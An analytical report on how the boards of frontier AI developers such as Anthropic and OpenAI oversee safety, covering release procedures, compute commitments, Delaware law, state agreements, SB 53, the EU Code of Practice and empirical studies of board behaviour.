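Staff who see something wrong also need a way to reach the board. Anthropic describes three channels for safety concerns: an alert system for incidents, a general forum, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the RSP. These help the directors only if serious reports reach them without passing through the manager involved. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular security clearance, so many people could notice an omission. The trustees have received regular briefings since April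 2026, when they also gained the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewer. The right to request a review is probably more useful than the briefings, which still come from the company.

### Strategy

An AI developer's largest decisions concern compute, the chips and data-centre capacity it uses to train and run its models. Management estimates how much the company will need and negotiates the contracts. Before the company signs, the board has to decide whether it should make so large a commitment and what would make it slow down or stop. A useful condition specifies the event that triggers it (such as a failed safety test), who decides whether that event has happened, and what the company will do with the capacity it has already paid for.

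Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months. If it keeps growing at anything like that pace, the commitments will be much easier to meet than they look, but the company needs that growth to meet them. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its own AI research.

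When an ordinary company's expansion goes wrong, its shareholders and lenders bear the loss. At a frontier AI developer, the bills for expansion may also make the company reluctant to delay a dangerous model, and the public would bear that risk. A board can fail at this function without making an obviously bad decision. Each contract may be reasonable when the directors approve it, but together the contracts can leave the company unable to afford to stop when the directors want to.

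### Service

A board needs enough expertise to question a test result, and directors who will tell the chief executive when a plan is bad. It will never know as much as the staff, but it doesn't have to, because someone who understands how testers can miss a model's abilities can ask a good question without having run the test. In most industries a retired executive's knowledge stays useful for years, but in AI it can be out of date within months. Many people with current knowledge work for a developer or used to, so independent experts are hard to find.

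If a board has a single expert, the other directors may treat that person's silence as approval. An expert who helped management design a safety plan is also poorly placed to judge it later. Frank advice is still valuable, but the board should know which members gave it.

Management handles the company's daily dealings with governments and researchers. Directors add something when a regulator or scientist can bring a concern directly to them. An AI developer's board needs outsiders who will bring it bad news, as well as contacts who can help the company. A former official whom the company appointed to help with lobbying may not bring bad news. The board has failed at this function if a government agency has serious doubts about a model and the directors learn of them from the newspapers.

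Some of the outside bodies that a board needs may not exist yet. Anthropic argues that wider outside review of its risk reports is not feasible because no well-established organisation can do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help such organisations develop, for example by committing to work with them. They also think that if the dangers of competition are as serious as Anthropic believes, it should press harder for regulation. Directors are well placed to raise both points, since managers have more urgent work than helping to set up outside scrutiny of the company.

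### The institutional role

Managers must apply a company's mission in everyday decisions, but the board must step in when the mission conflicts with what investors, founders or staff want. Staff can be as powerful as investors when they own shares and could easily join a rival. Founders are a particular difficulty at Anthropic because they hold most of the votes on general shareholder matters and often speak for the mission themselves.

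Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit reports. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is not evidence that Anthropic has given up any opportunity.

A board is more likely to accept that whatever the company wants to do serves its mission than to abandon the mission openly. Anthropic, for example, argues that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it didn't stay at the frontier. That may well be true, but the same argument could justify almost any release. Before each release, the directors therefore need to ask what the company would lose by delaying and what evidence would persuade them to delay.

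Directors must also ensure that what the company publishes about its models, tests and failings is true and omits nothing that would change a reader's mind. Management drafts these documents and holds the evidence. An ordinary company's board answers mainly to shareholders, who can vote against it. The people an AI developer puts at risk have no vote and often no contract with it, so misleading them may have no consequences for years.

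In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several failures to follow its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out the model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal. Disclosure was better than silence, but the company itself found the faults, chose what to disclose and decided how serious they were. Anthropic explains its reasoning in more detail in the risk reports introduced in 2026, but Williams and Freund still describe the company as "grading its own homework".

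### A failed test that never reached the board

Nicholson and Kiel's diagnostic framework also works for an AI developer. In an invented case, a developer's safety committee must approve the release of any model above a certain danger level. Its policy lists twelve tests. In one, testers try to make the model help create a dangerous virus. The policy allows the safeguards to fail in at most one attempt in a hundred, but they fail in nine. The committee receives a two-page summary stating that the model met the standard in eleven areas and that work on safeguards continues. It approves the release after twenty minutes. Three weeks later, outside researchers find the weakness.

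An investigator would start with the committee's legal powers. If its charter entitled it only to a summary of the results, the charter was at fault, and better directors might not have done any better. If the committee had a right to all the results and could have delayed the release, then it lacked information, expertise or will, and perhaps more than one of these.

The summary mentions eleven areas, but the policy lists twelve tests, so a director who knew the policy should have asked about the twelfth. If nobody did, the committee may have lacked expertise, or its members may have been tired or busy. The investigator could give each director the full results, without comment, and ask which results matter. Directors who pick out the nine failures at once could have understood the problem if they had seen it. If they cannot explain why nine failures in a hundred is worse than one, the complete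 results would not have helped them. Since everyone knows what went wrong by the time of the interviews, the investigator should mix in results from other models and look at the questions the directors asked about earlier releases.

A lack of information is the best explanation if the directors understood such results when they got them, had tried to get complete results, and had no reason to suspect an omission. The clue in the summary is evidence against that explanation here. It would be weaker evidence if earlier summaries had also grouped the tests into eleven areas.

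Lack of will is the hardest to establish because directors who would rather not know can arrange not to be told, which can look like lack of information. The investigator would look for a question that somebody raised and then dropped, a right to outside tests that the committee never used, or an earlier omission that nobody followed up. The investigator would also look at what the committee did after the discovery. Directors who had wanted the information but not received it would normally be angry, find out who wrote the summary and change how results reach them. If they accept a vague explanation and keep the same arrangements, they probably did not much want the information.

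If the committee lacked information, the head of testing should send it every result directly, in a fixed format. If it lacked expertise, it needs a new member or its own adviser. Neither change would help much if the committee was unwilling to act, and the people who appoint the directors would then have to replace some directors.

Self-assessment questionnaires are of limited help in finding a board's weaknesses. Asahak and colleagues analysed self-assessments by 1,546 board members in Australia and found that information management, risk management and oversight of strategy were separate dimensions. A board can therefore rate itself well on one and badly on another, which fits the idea that these are different problems. But the questions about who sits on the board did not form a clear dimension, so the survey is a poor way to detect missing expertise. Directors who were never told about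 a failed test may also sincerely rate their information as excellent.

### What experts recommended in 2023

Some of these functions had expert support before most developers had anything like them. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to take a survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 responded. They rated up to 50 statements about what developers should do, on a scale from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (2), and could also answer "I don't know".

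One statement was that developers should have a board risk committee, a permanent committee of directors that oversees risk management. Another was that they should have an internal audit team, independent of senior management, that reports directly to the board. The table gives the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed with these and some related statements. Fewer people answered some of the statements because those were optional.

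| Statement | Answers | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 51 | 92.2% |
| Commission outside audits of governance | 37 | 86.5% |
| Have an internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% |
| Have a board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% |
| Have a chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% |
| Treat internal use of models like external release | 36 | 77.8% |

Only two people disagreed with having a board risk committee, and three with having an internal audit team. As far as Schuett and colleagues could tell from public information, no developer then had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

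These numbers are less impressive than they look because respondents agreed with almost everything. Average agreement across the 50 statements was 85.2%, slightly higher than agreement with the board risk committee proposal. The statements were also abstract, which Schuett and colleagues suspect made them easier to accept. The researchers did not ask how much power a risk committee should have, whether it should be able to stop a release, or why respondents answered as they did. They chose the sample themselves, mostly from people with a record in AI safety and governance, and later suggested including experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

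About half of the respondents worked for AI developers. On average, they rated a board risk committee higher than academics did (1.61 against 1.00), but rated internal audit (1.12 against 1.73) and pausing (1.36 against 1.91) lower. The developers' employees may have preferred oversight by directors to an audit team or a rule that could stop their work. But the groups were small and none of the differences on single statements was statistically significant, so the pattern could equally be due to chance.

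### Why an ethics board cannot decide for the directors

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) argues that part-time directors need an independent ally in the company. An ethics board could advise them on research priorities, commercial strategy and new investors. It could also examine a model's risks, review how the company manages risk, and give whistleblowers a trusted contact.

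An ethics board inside the company could get information more easily, but managers or directors could disband it. A board set up as a separate organisation would be more independent, and a contract could bind the company to its decisions. The company could still break the contract, and the worst legal consequence would be having to pay for the breach. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Those decisions are much narrower in scope than whether to train a more powerful model.

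Advice can improve most of the nine functions, but advisers cannot perform them. They normally have no power to dismiss a chief executive or refuse a compute contract, and they see only the questions brought to them. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it, and directors could make the same mistake. A director who approves a release because the ethics board had no objection still has to know what it looked at.

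Companies have also found ethics boards easy to drop or ignore. Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a plan to put Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. They could do little else to oppose the plan, whereas Axon's directors could have voted it down.

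## What law, state agreements and company rules require

A board can neglect some of the nine functions without breaking any rule. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' basic duties. OpenAI has also made commitments to two state attorneys general, and California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for the largest AI developers. Each company has also written its own rules. Outsiders can enforce some of these rules, but a company can drop others whenever it chooses.

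### Delaware's duty of oversight

Directors of a Delaware company must try in good faith to find out whether the company is obeying the law. They breach this duty if they make no attempt to set up a system that brings problems to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over accusations that it had rewarded doctors for sending it patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen set out the test for liability in 1996, when Delaware's Court of Chancery approved a settlement of the suit, and the state's Supreme Court adopted it ten years later.

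The plaintiffs must show bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors are not in breach merely because their system works badly. Allen thought such a claim might be the hardest in company law to win, and for two decades courts dismissed most of these suits early.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries of Texas makes little besides ice cream. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and the company recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained board records that contained almost nothing about food safety. The board had no committee for it, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings about contamination for years, but the minutes included no evidence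 that they had told the directors.

Blue Bell's directors answered that the company had safety manuals and regular government inspections, and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to continue because, in its view, none of this meant that the board itself had tried to monitor the one risk on which the whole business depended.

The Boeing case had similar facts on a larger scale. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders who obtained more than 630,000 pages of company records found that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that employees' safety complaints did not reach the directors. After the first crash, the directors accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe. The shareholders also alleged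 that one director had told reporters about early safety discussions that did not appear in the records.

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim against the directors proceed in September 2021. Because the records did not mention the discussions, she was willing to infer that they had not taken place. The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, and the company agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience. Neither the Boeing case nor the Blue Bell case went to a full trial, so the rulings show what kind of complaint can proceed but do not establish that the directors were liable.

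An AI developer's board could probably defeat a similar complaint with a safety committee, a schedule of briefings and minutes that mention them, even if the directors asked few questions. A shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and must first persuade the court that the directors cannot fairly decide whether the company should sue them. The shareholder needs specific facts to show this, and has to find them before the court will order anyone to testify. Any money recovered goes to the company, and there is none to recover if a model harms the public at no cost to its developer.

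The duty also concerns lawbreaking much more than risk-taking. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored the danger of mortgage losses, because misjudging a business risk is not in itself bad faith. Training a dangerous model can be legal, but California now requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so directors who never ask whether the company does so are probably more exposed to liability than they were in 2024.

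### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

PBC directors must also balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Anthropic defines its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Delaware's statute does not assign weights to these interests. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and reach a result that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board could meet that standard whether it released a risky model or delayed it for a year.

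Only shareholders with enough stock can sue to enforce the balance. They need 2% of the company's shares or, for a listed company, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts Anthropic's value at around $1.3 trillion, 2% of which would be $26 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives a closing price of $106.45 on 30 November 2026, so about 18,800 shares would be enough at that price. Any large pension fund could meet the threshold, and several small holders could combine to do so. OpenAI is not listed, so its investors need the full 2%.

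People whom a model might harm have no right to sue to enforce this duty. But shareholders could use it to complain that the company is too careful, since their financial interests are one of the three things the directors must balance. A PBC must also send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but Delaware does not require an outside party to check it.

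### Inspecting the board's records

Marchand and the Boeing shareholders got their evidence through section 220 of Delaware's company law, which lets a shareholder inspect a company's records for a proper purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if the shareholder has some credible evidence of it, but general curiosity about safety does not. The law sets no minimum holding, so a person with one Anthropic share can make a request.

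In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of records a stockholder can inspect. The statute now lists them, and the ones useful for checking on a board are minutes of board and committee meetings, papers that the directors received in connection with actions they took, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The stockholder must describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce something equivalent. To get anything further, such as emails, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. The company can also demand confidentiality and black out unrelated passages.

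A case like Marchand's would partly survive this change, because minutes can still show that a board never discussed a risk, but it is now harder to show what managers knew at the time. In the invented case of the failed virus test, a shareholder could obtain the two-page summary that the committee saw before approving the release, but probably not the full results, which the committee never received. Without a leak, a regulator or outside researchers, the shareholder would not know there was anything to look for.

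The phrase "in connection with actions they took" may cause a problem at Anthropic, where directors normally receive a risk report after the chief executive has approved it. If they discuss the report and take no action, the company could argue that stockholders can inspect only the minutes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is also separate from the company, so a stockholder's right to company records does not obviously extend to the trustees' minutes.

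Stock-exchange rules normally provide some protection without a lawsuit. Nasdaq requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to leave executives' pay and the choice of new directors to independent directors. Anthropic is exempt from all three requirements because it is a controlled company, though it still needs an independent audit committee. That committee oversees the accounts, and the rule does not extend its work to model safety.

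### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's directors have more specific duties because the company needed two attorneys general not to oppose its reorganisation in October 2025. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California each obtained commitments from OpenAI. These commitments appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

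The most important commitment changes the balancing duty for directors of OpenAI Group. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. Unlike Anthropic's directors, they may not weigh lost revenue against the danger of a release. The rule is in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation and also covers every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role.

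OpenAI can still argue that a release serves the mission. The boundaries of "safety and security" are also uncertain, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation, according to a review of the agreements by Not For Private Gain (2026). In its earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group regretted that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict. It also seems unclear whether the rule covers a large compute contract, which is a commercial decision that can affect safety later.

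The SSC can require safeguards and halt the release of a model even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The California memorandum goes further and promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with practice before the reorganisation. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company define that right. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to publish the details.

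The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He must receive whatever information the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about safety. If managers leave something out of the board papers, neither the directors nor he will see it.

The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This is a strong formal right, and a committee of part-time directors could use it to get its own analysts. But the directors would have to ask for them, and most of those directors also sit on the company board that would pay. The memorandum sets no minimum number of staff or budget.

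OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission". The report need not mention a decision to delay a model, a disagreement with the SSC or a serious failure. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to explain when the SSC has used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents and what resources it has, but a report could meet the requirement without any of this.

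The OpenAI company's board must have a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors may sit on its audit and risk, pay, and nominating committees. These terms are stricter than those Nasdaq applies to Anthropic. But the OpenAI company's board decides who counts as independent, and Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Directors who also sit on the Foundation's board must take yearly training on their separate duties. Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment appears to meet this requirement.

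The agreements also help settle who can remove a director, because neither describes the Foundation's power of removal as exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They could therefore punish a director for putting safety first but could not quickly replace the whole board.

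Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior managers must be available to meet them every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes over it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

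Members of the public cannot sue under the memorandum, so they depend on the attorneys general to enforce it. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, doubts that state officials have the resources or political will to supervise companies of this kind, and would prefer a federal charter for frontier developers. *Not For Private Gain* is more hopeful, because officials can now ask questions at regular meetings without first opening an inquiry. The meetings should help, but officials will still hear mainly from the people they supervise. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so the state would have to ask a court to order compliance or rely on its general powers over charities.

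### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure they do. Developers choose those practices themselves, and SB 53 does not require a board committee, a vote by the directors or an independent audit.

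Under the Act, a large developer must give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers and breaches of the Act. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, and this is the only information the Act requires directors to receive. A director accused in a report does not receive it. The board therefore gets information that management did not select, although managers may still write the responses.

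A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, so bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

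New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It has a similar requirement for internal governance practices, so it adds little to a board's duties, but it does add a second enforcer. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who must report a safety incident within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

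The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed provisions on who should do what. Published in July 2025, it offers companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a signatory divides responsibility for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four parts:

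- Oversight belongs to the management body in its supervisory function, which usually means the board, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks belongs to senior managers.
- Support and monitoring should go to an executive who does not also run research or product development.
- Assurance means that internal auditors or a similar unit, with outside auditors where appropriate, tell the supervising body whether the whole process is adequate.

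A company can meet the first part by giving the task to a risk or audit committee. The management body must also ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This comes close to the internal audit team that 86% of the experts in the 2023 survey wanted, but companies can adapt the division of work to their own structure and need outside assurance only "as appropriate".

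OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, shows how much discretion those rules leave companies. For EU purposes, it assigns oversight of systemic risk to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in Europe. Those directors may be able to keep a model off the European market, but a subsidiary's board cannot normally stop its parent from training one in California. The framework's section on responsibilities does not name an internal auditor or anyone else who will provide assurance.

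The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code remains voluntary, so the office would have to show that a company had breached the Act. A signatory that had ignored the Code would find it harder to argue that it had complied with the Act.

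### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets out the company's release process. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of managers from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker identifies the decision-maker as the chief executive or a delegate, who can accept or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) then "provides oversight of these decisions".

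The framework predates the agreements with the attorneys general, which give the committee a stronger role. Journalists have described that role very differently because, under these texts, management decides whether a model is safe enough, but the committee can overrule a decision to release it. The phrase "effective approval right" suggests that a release needs the committee's consent. The unpublished contract determines whether the committee must vote each time or a release can go ahead if nobody objects.

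In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But Not For Private Gain observes that the framework did not yet specify these safeguards, because OpenAI had intended to add them before it built such a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. In the meantime, the SSC had the power to intervene but had no agreed standard for judging whether management's safeguards were sufficient.

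OpenAI's two frameworks also differ in legal force. According to Not For Private Gain, the company risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the weaker of the two. That framework applies mainly to released models, and under it OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. The Preparedness Framework covers internal use and commits OpenAI to stop development at the Critical level until safeguards are in place. OpenAI's lawyers run the process for updating the Frontier Governance Framework. The SSC sees material updates "for oversight", but the text does not require its approval.

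At Anthropic, the process centres on a risk report that the company publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in July 2026, it has four steps:

1. Staff assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
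4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The directors and trustees usually learn of a decision after the officers have made it. They also receive the internal criticism, which helps them see what the staff disagreed about. But if they object, they have to reverse the decision rather than withhold consent, and by then the company may have told customers when to expect the model.

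The exception is a decision based on marginal risk, which both the board and the trust must approve. This requirement applies only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, and the policy does not specify who judges that. Officers who wanted to avoid a vote could put more weight on the model's benefits. Williams and Freund proposed a rule based on the model's measured capabilities, which would be harder to avoid.

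When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between risk reports, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but the steps that involve the board and the trust apply only to the full reports. The trustees may still learn about these risks through their regular briefings. The policy guarantees directors only quarterly updates on alleged breaches of the policy and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk.

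The board can sometimes force an outside review. Anthropic's policy requires one if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The board or the trust can decide that important information was left out, even if the officers disagree. About once a year, an outside firm must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. No outsider can directly enforce these requirements, because Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate documents.

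A decision in November 2026 shows how much authority the chief executive has. Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI quotes him as saying that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Neither WPXI nor Scripps News mentions a vote by the directors or trustees. They may well have discussed the decision, but the policy did not require their approval, and it generally would not require their approval to resume.

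### The nine functions compared with the rules

The table covers the rules that apply to OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026. Entries marked "Both" come from Delaware law, SB 53 or the EU Code. Many entries are duties of the company, which it could fulfil without any work by the board.

| Function | Both | OpenAI only | Anthropic only | Who outside can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the risk limit and approve the framework | Publish and follow a framework (SB 53); oversight by a supervisory body (EU Code) | SSC sees material updates to one framework | Board approves policy changes | California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office; nobody for Anthropic's own rule |
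| 2. Review dangerous models | Oversight by a supervisory body (EU Code) | SSC has an approval right and can halt releases | Board and trust approve only if marginal risk plays a major role | Attorneys general for OpenAI; AI Office for both |
| 3. Appoint, assess, pay and remove the chief executive | Board has the power, with no set process | Only independent directors on the pay committee | None | California's attorney general, for OpenAI's committee |
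| 4. Secure unfiltered information | A reporting system (Delaware); staff reports every quarter (SB 53); assurance (EU Code) | SSC chair receives the company board's safety information | Quarterly updates on alleged breaches | Shareholders, California's attorney general, AI Office |
| 5. Approve direction and compute, with conditions for stopping | No specific rule | No specific rule on compute | No specific rule on compute | Shareholders, through the PBC balancing duty |
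| 6. Supply expertise and frank advice | Resources for those managing risk (EU Code) | Staff and resources on the Foundation's request | None for directors | California's attorney general, AI Office |
| 7. Maintain outside links | None for directors | Foundation directors available to meet the state twice a year | None for directors | California's attorney general |
| 8. Hold the company to its mission | Balance profit, people affected and public benefit (Delaware) | Consider only the mission on safety | None beyond the balancing duty | Shareholders with large enough holdings; attorneys general for OpenAI |
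| 9. Account truthfully | No misleading statements on catastrophic risk (SB 53); statement to stockholders every two years (Delaware) | Public report every year | Disclosure rules for listed companies | California's attorney general; also investors and the federal securities regulator for Anthropic |

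## What minutes, interviews and surveys show about boards at work

A company can follow every rule in that table even if its directors do little more than attend meetings. To learn what directors do, researchers have to read the records of their meetings or ask them, but they rarely get the chance. In *Towards a Synthesis of the Board-Strategy Relationship*, Bezemer, Pugliese and colleagues reviewed 152 journal studies of boards and strategy published between 2008 and 2020. About 69% relied on archival data, and only eight examined how boards make strategic decisions. The few researchers who have had such access studied ordinary companies, so their findings apply to AI developers only by analogy.

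### A year of minutes from eleven companies

Eleven Israeli companies let the finance researchers Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read a year of their boards' minutes, which recorded what each person said. The Israeli state owned nine of the companies outright and about half of the other two. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2011), a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, classified what happened at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. The minutes ran to 4,758 pages and covered 2,459 items, of which 1,422 ended in a decision and 1,037 were updates. Schwartz-Ziv did all the classifying and checked it at least twice, but no one else repeated it.

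| What the directors did | Average company | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for more information or an update | 8.0% | 1.0% | 21.1% |
| Made a small change to a proposal | 4.7% | 0% | 10.9% |
| Took an active part in shaping what the company would do | 3.4% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Split their vote | 3.3% | 0% | 18.8% |
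| Had more than one option to choose from | 1.0% | 0% | 4.6% |

The first three rows are percentages of all items, and the last three are percentages of decisions. The journal article by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) puts disagreement with the chief executive at 2.5%. Some summaries of the study give 3.3%, which is the figure for split votes.

Directors were more active than any single row suggests. In 63% of meetings, they asked for information, changed something or departed from the chief executive's view at least once. But they didn't always spend that effort on the largest questions. Only 15 of the 2,459 items dealt with strategy as a topic in its own right. One board took two meetings to decide which employees should get company cars, compared other firms' practice and wrote a new policy. At another company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board afterwards.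 The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call the boards "active monitors", partly because 69% of all items were supervisory. That category includes formalities such as approving old minutes and choosing someone to chair the meeting. Without the formalities, the share is still 64%.

The minutes reveal the most about chief executives who left. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of replacing him or her, and in at least two cases the board had forced the change without any public sign. One chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at running the company. When the operating figures got worse, he stopped reporting them to the board. Many months later the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person, and some of them told him so. He found another job,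 and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

The case supports Adams and Ferreira's assumption that directors cannot simply punish a chief executive for withholding information, even where that assumption looked least convincing. This board had received the figures regularly and still took many months to act.

Minutes this detailed are good evidence of whether directors ask for information, examine what they approve and discuss large commitments. Because a chief executive can also phone directors between meetings, the minutes are poor evidence of the advice directors give. They also contain little about a board's links with regulators or scientists.

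### Why a low rate of dissent proves little

Directors voted against the chief executive in one decision out of forty, but two pairs of cases from the same minutes suggest they were not a rubber stamp.

In the first pair, both boards thought their chief executive's budget was far too high. One demanded large cuts, and its vote counted as disagreement. The other gave in after its chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and its vote counted as agreement.

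In the second pair, two boards had to decide whether to approve expensive early-retirement plans. One accepted a single total for the costs, although the chief executive had not explained what it included. The other received a detailed breakdown, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire instead, and waited until the next meeting for the answers. Both boards then approved their plans, so a count of votes would not show that only one had examined what it was approving.

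Suppose managers at each of two companies prepare 100 proposals, 20 of them bad, and each board rejects two of the bad ones, a rejection rate of 2%. At the first company, the directors' early questions have already led managers to repair the other 18, whereas at the second the directors ask no questions and approve all 18.

Directors also have reasons to hide disagreement. The minutes contain plenty of argument before votes, but directors in the minority often voted with the majority. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach connect this with a 1998 model by the economist Vincent Warther, in which directors who dissent risk losing their seat. A high rate of dissent would be no easier to interpret than a low one, since it could come from careful directors, badly prepared proposals or a feud.

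### How directors describe their job

For *Corporate directors' implicit theories of the roles and duties of boards* (2021), Boivie, Withers and colleagues interviewed 50 directors and executives of American listed companies for about an hour each. They recruited them through referrals, emails and executive courses at two universities. In more than 1,000 pages of transcripts, nobody used "monitoring" or "control" to describe a director's duties.

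Nearly all the directors saw themselves as partners who help the chief executive make better decisions. They disagreed about whether they mainly served shareholders or supported managers, but they described their work in much the same way. They almost never tried to vote down a proposal. If they lost confidence in the chief executive's decisions, they would look for a replacement.

When the interviewers asked directly about catching dishonest managers, directors said it was not their role and probably not possible. One said, "you can't stop people from doing complicit fraud". A chief executive said that stealing a fortune from the company would take only one accomplice.

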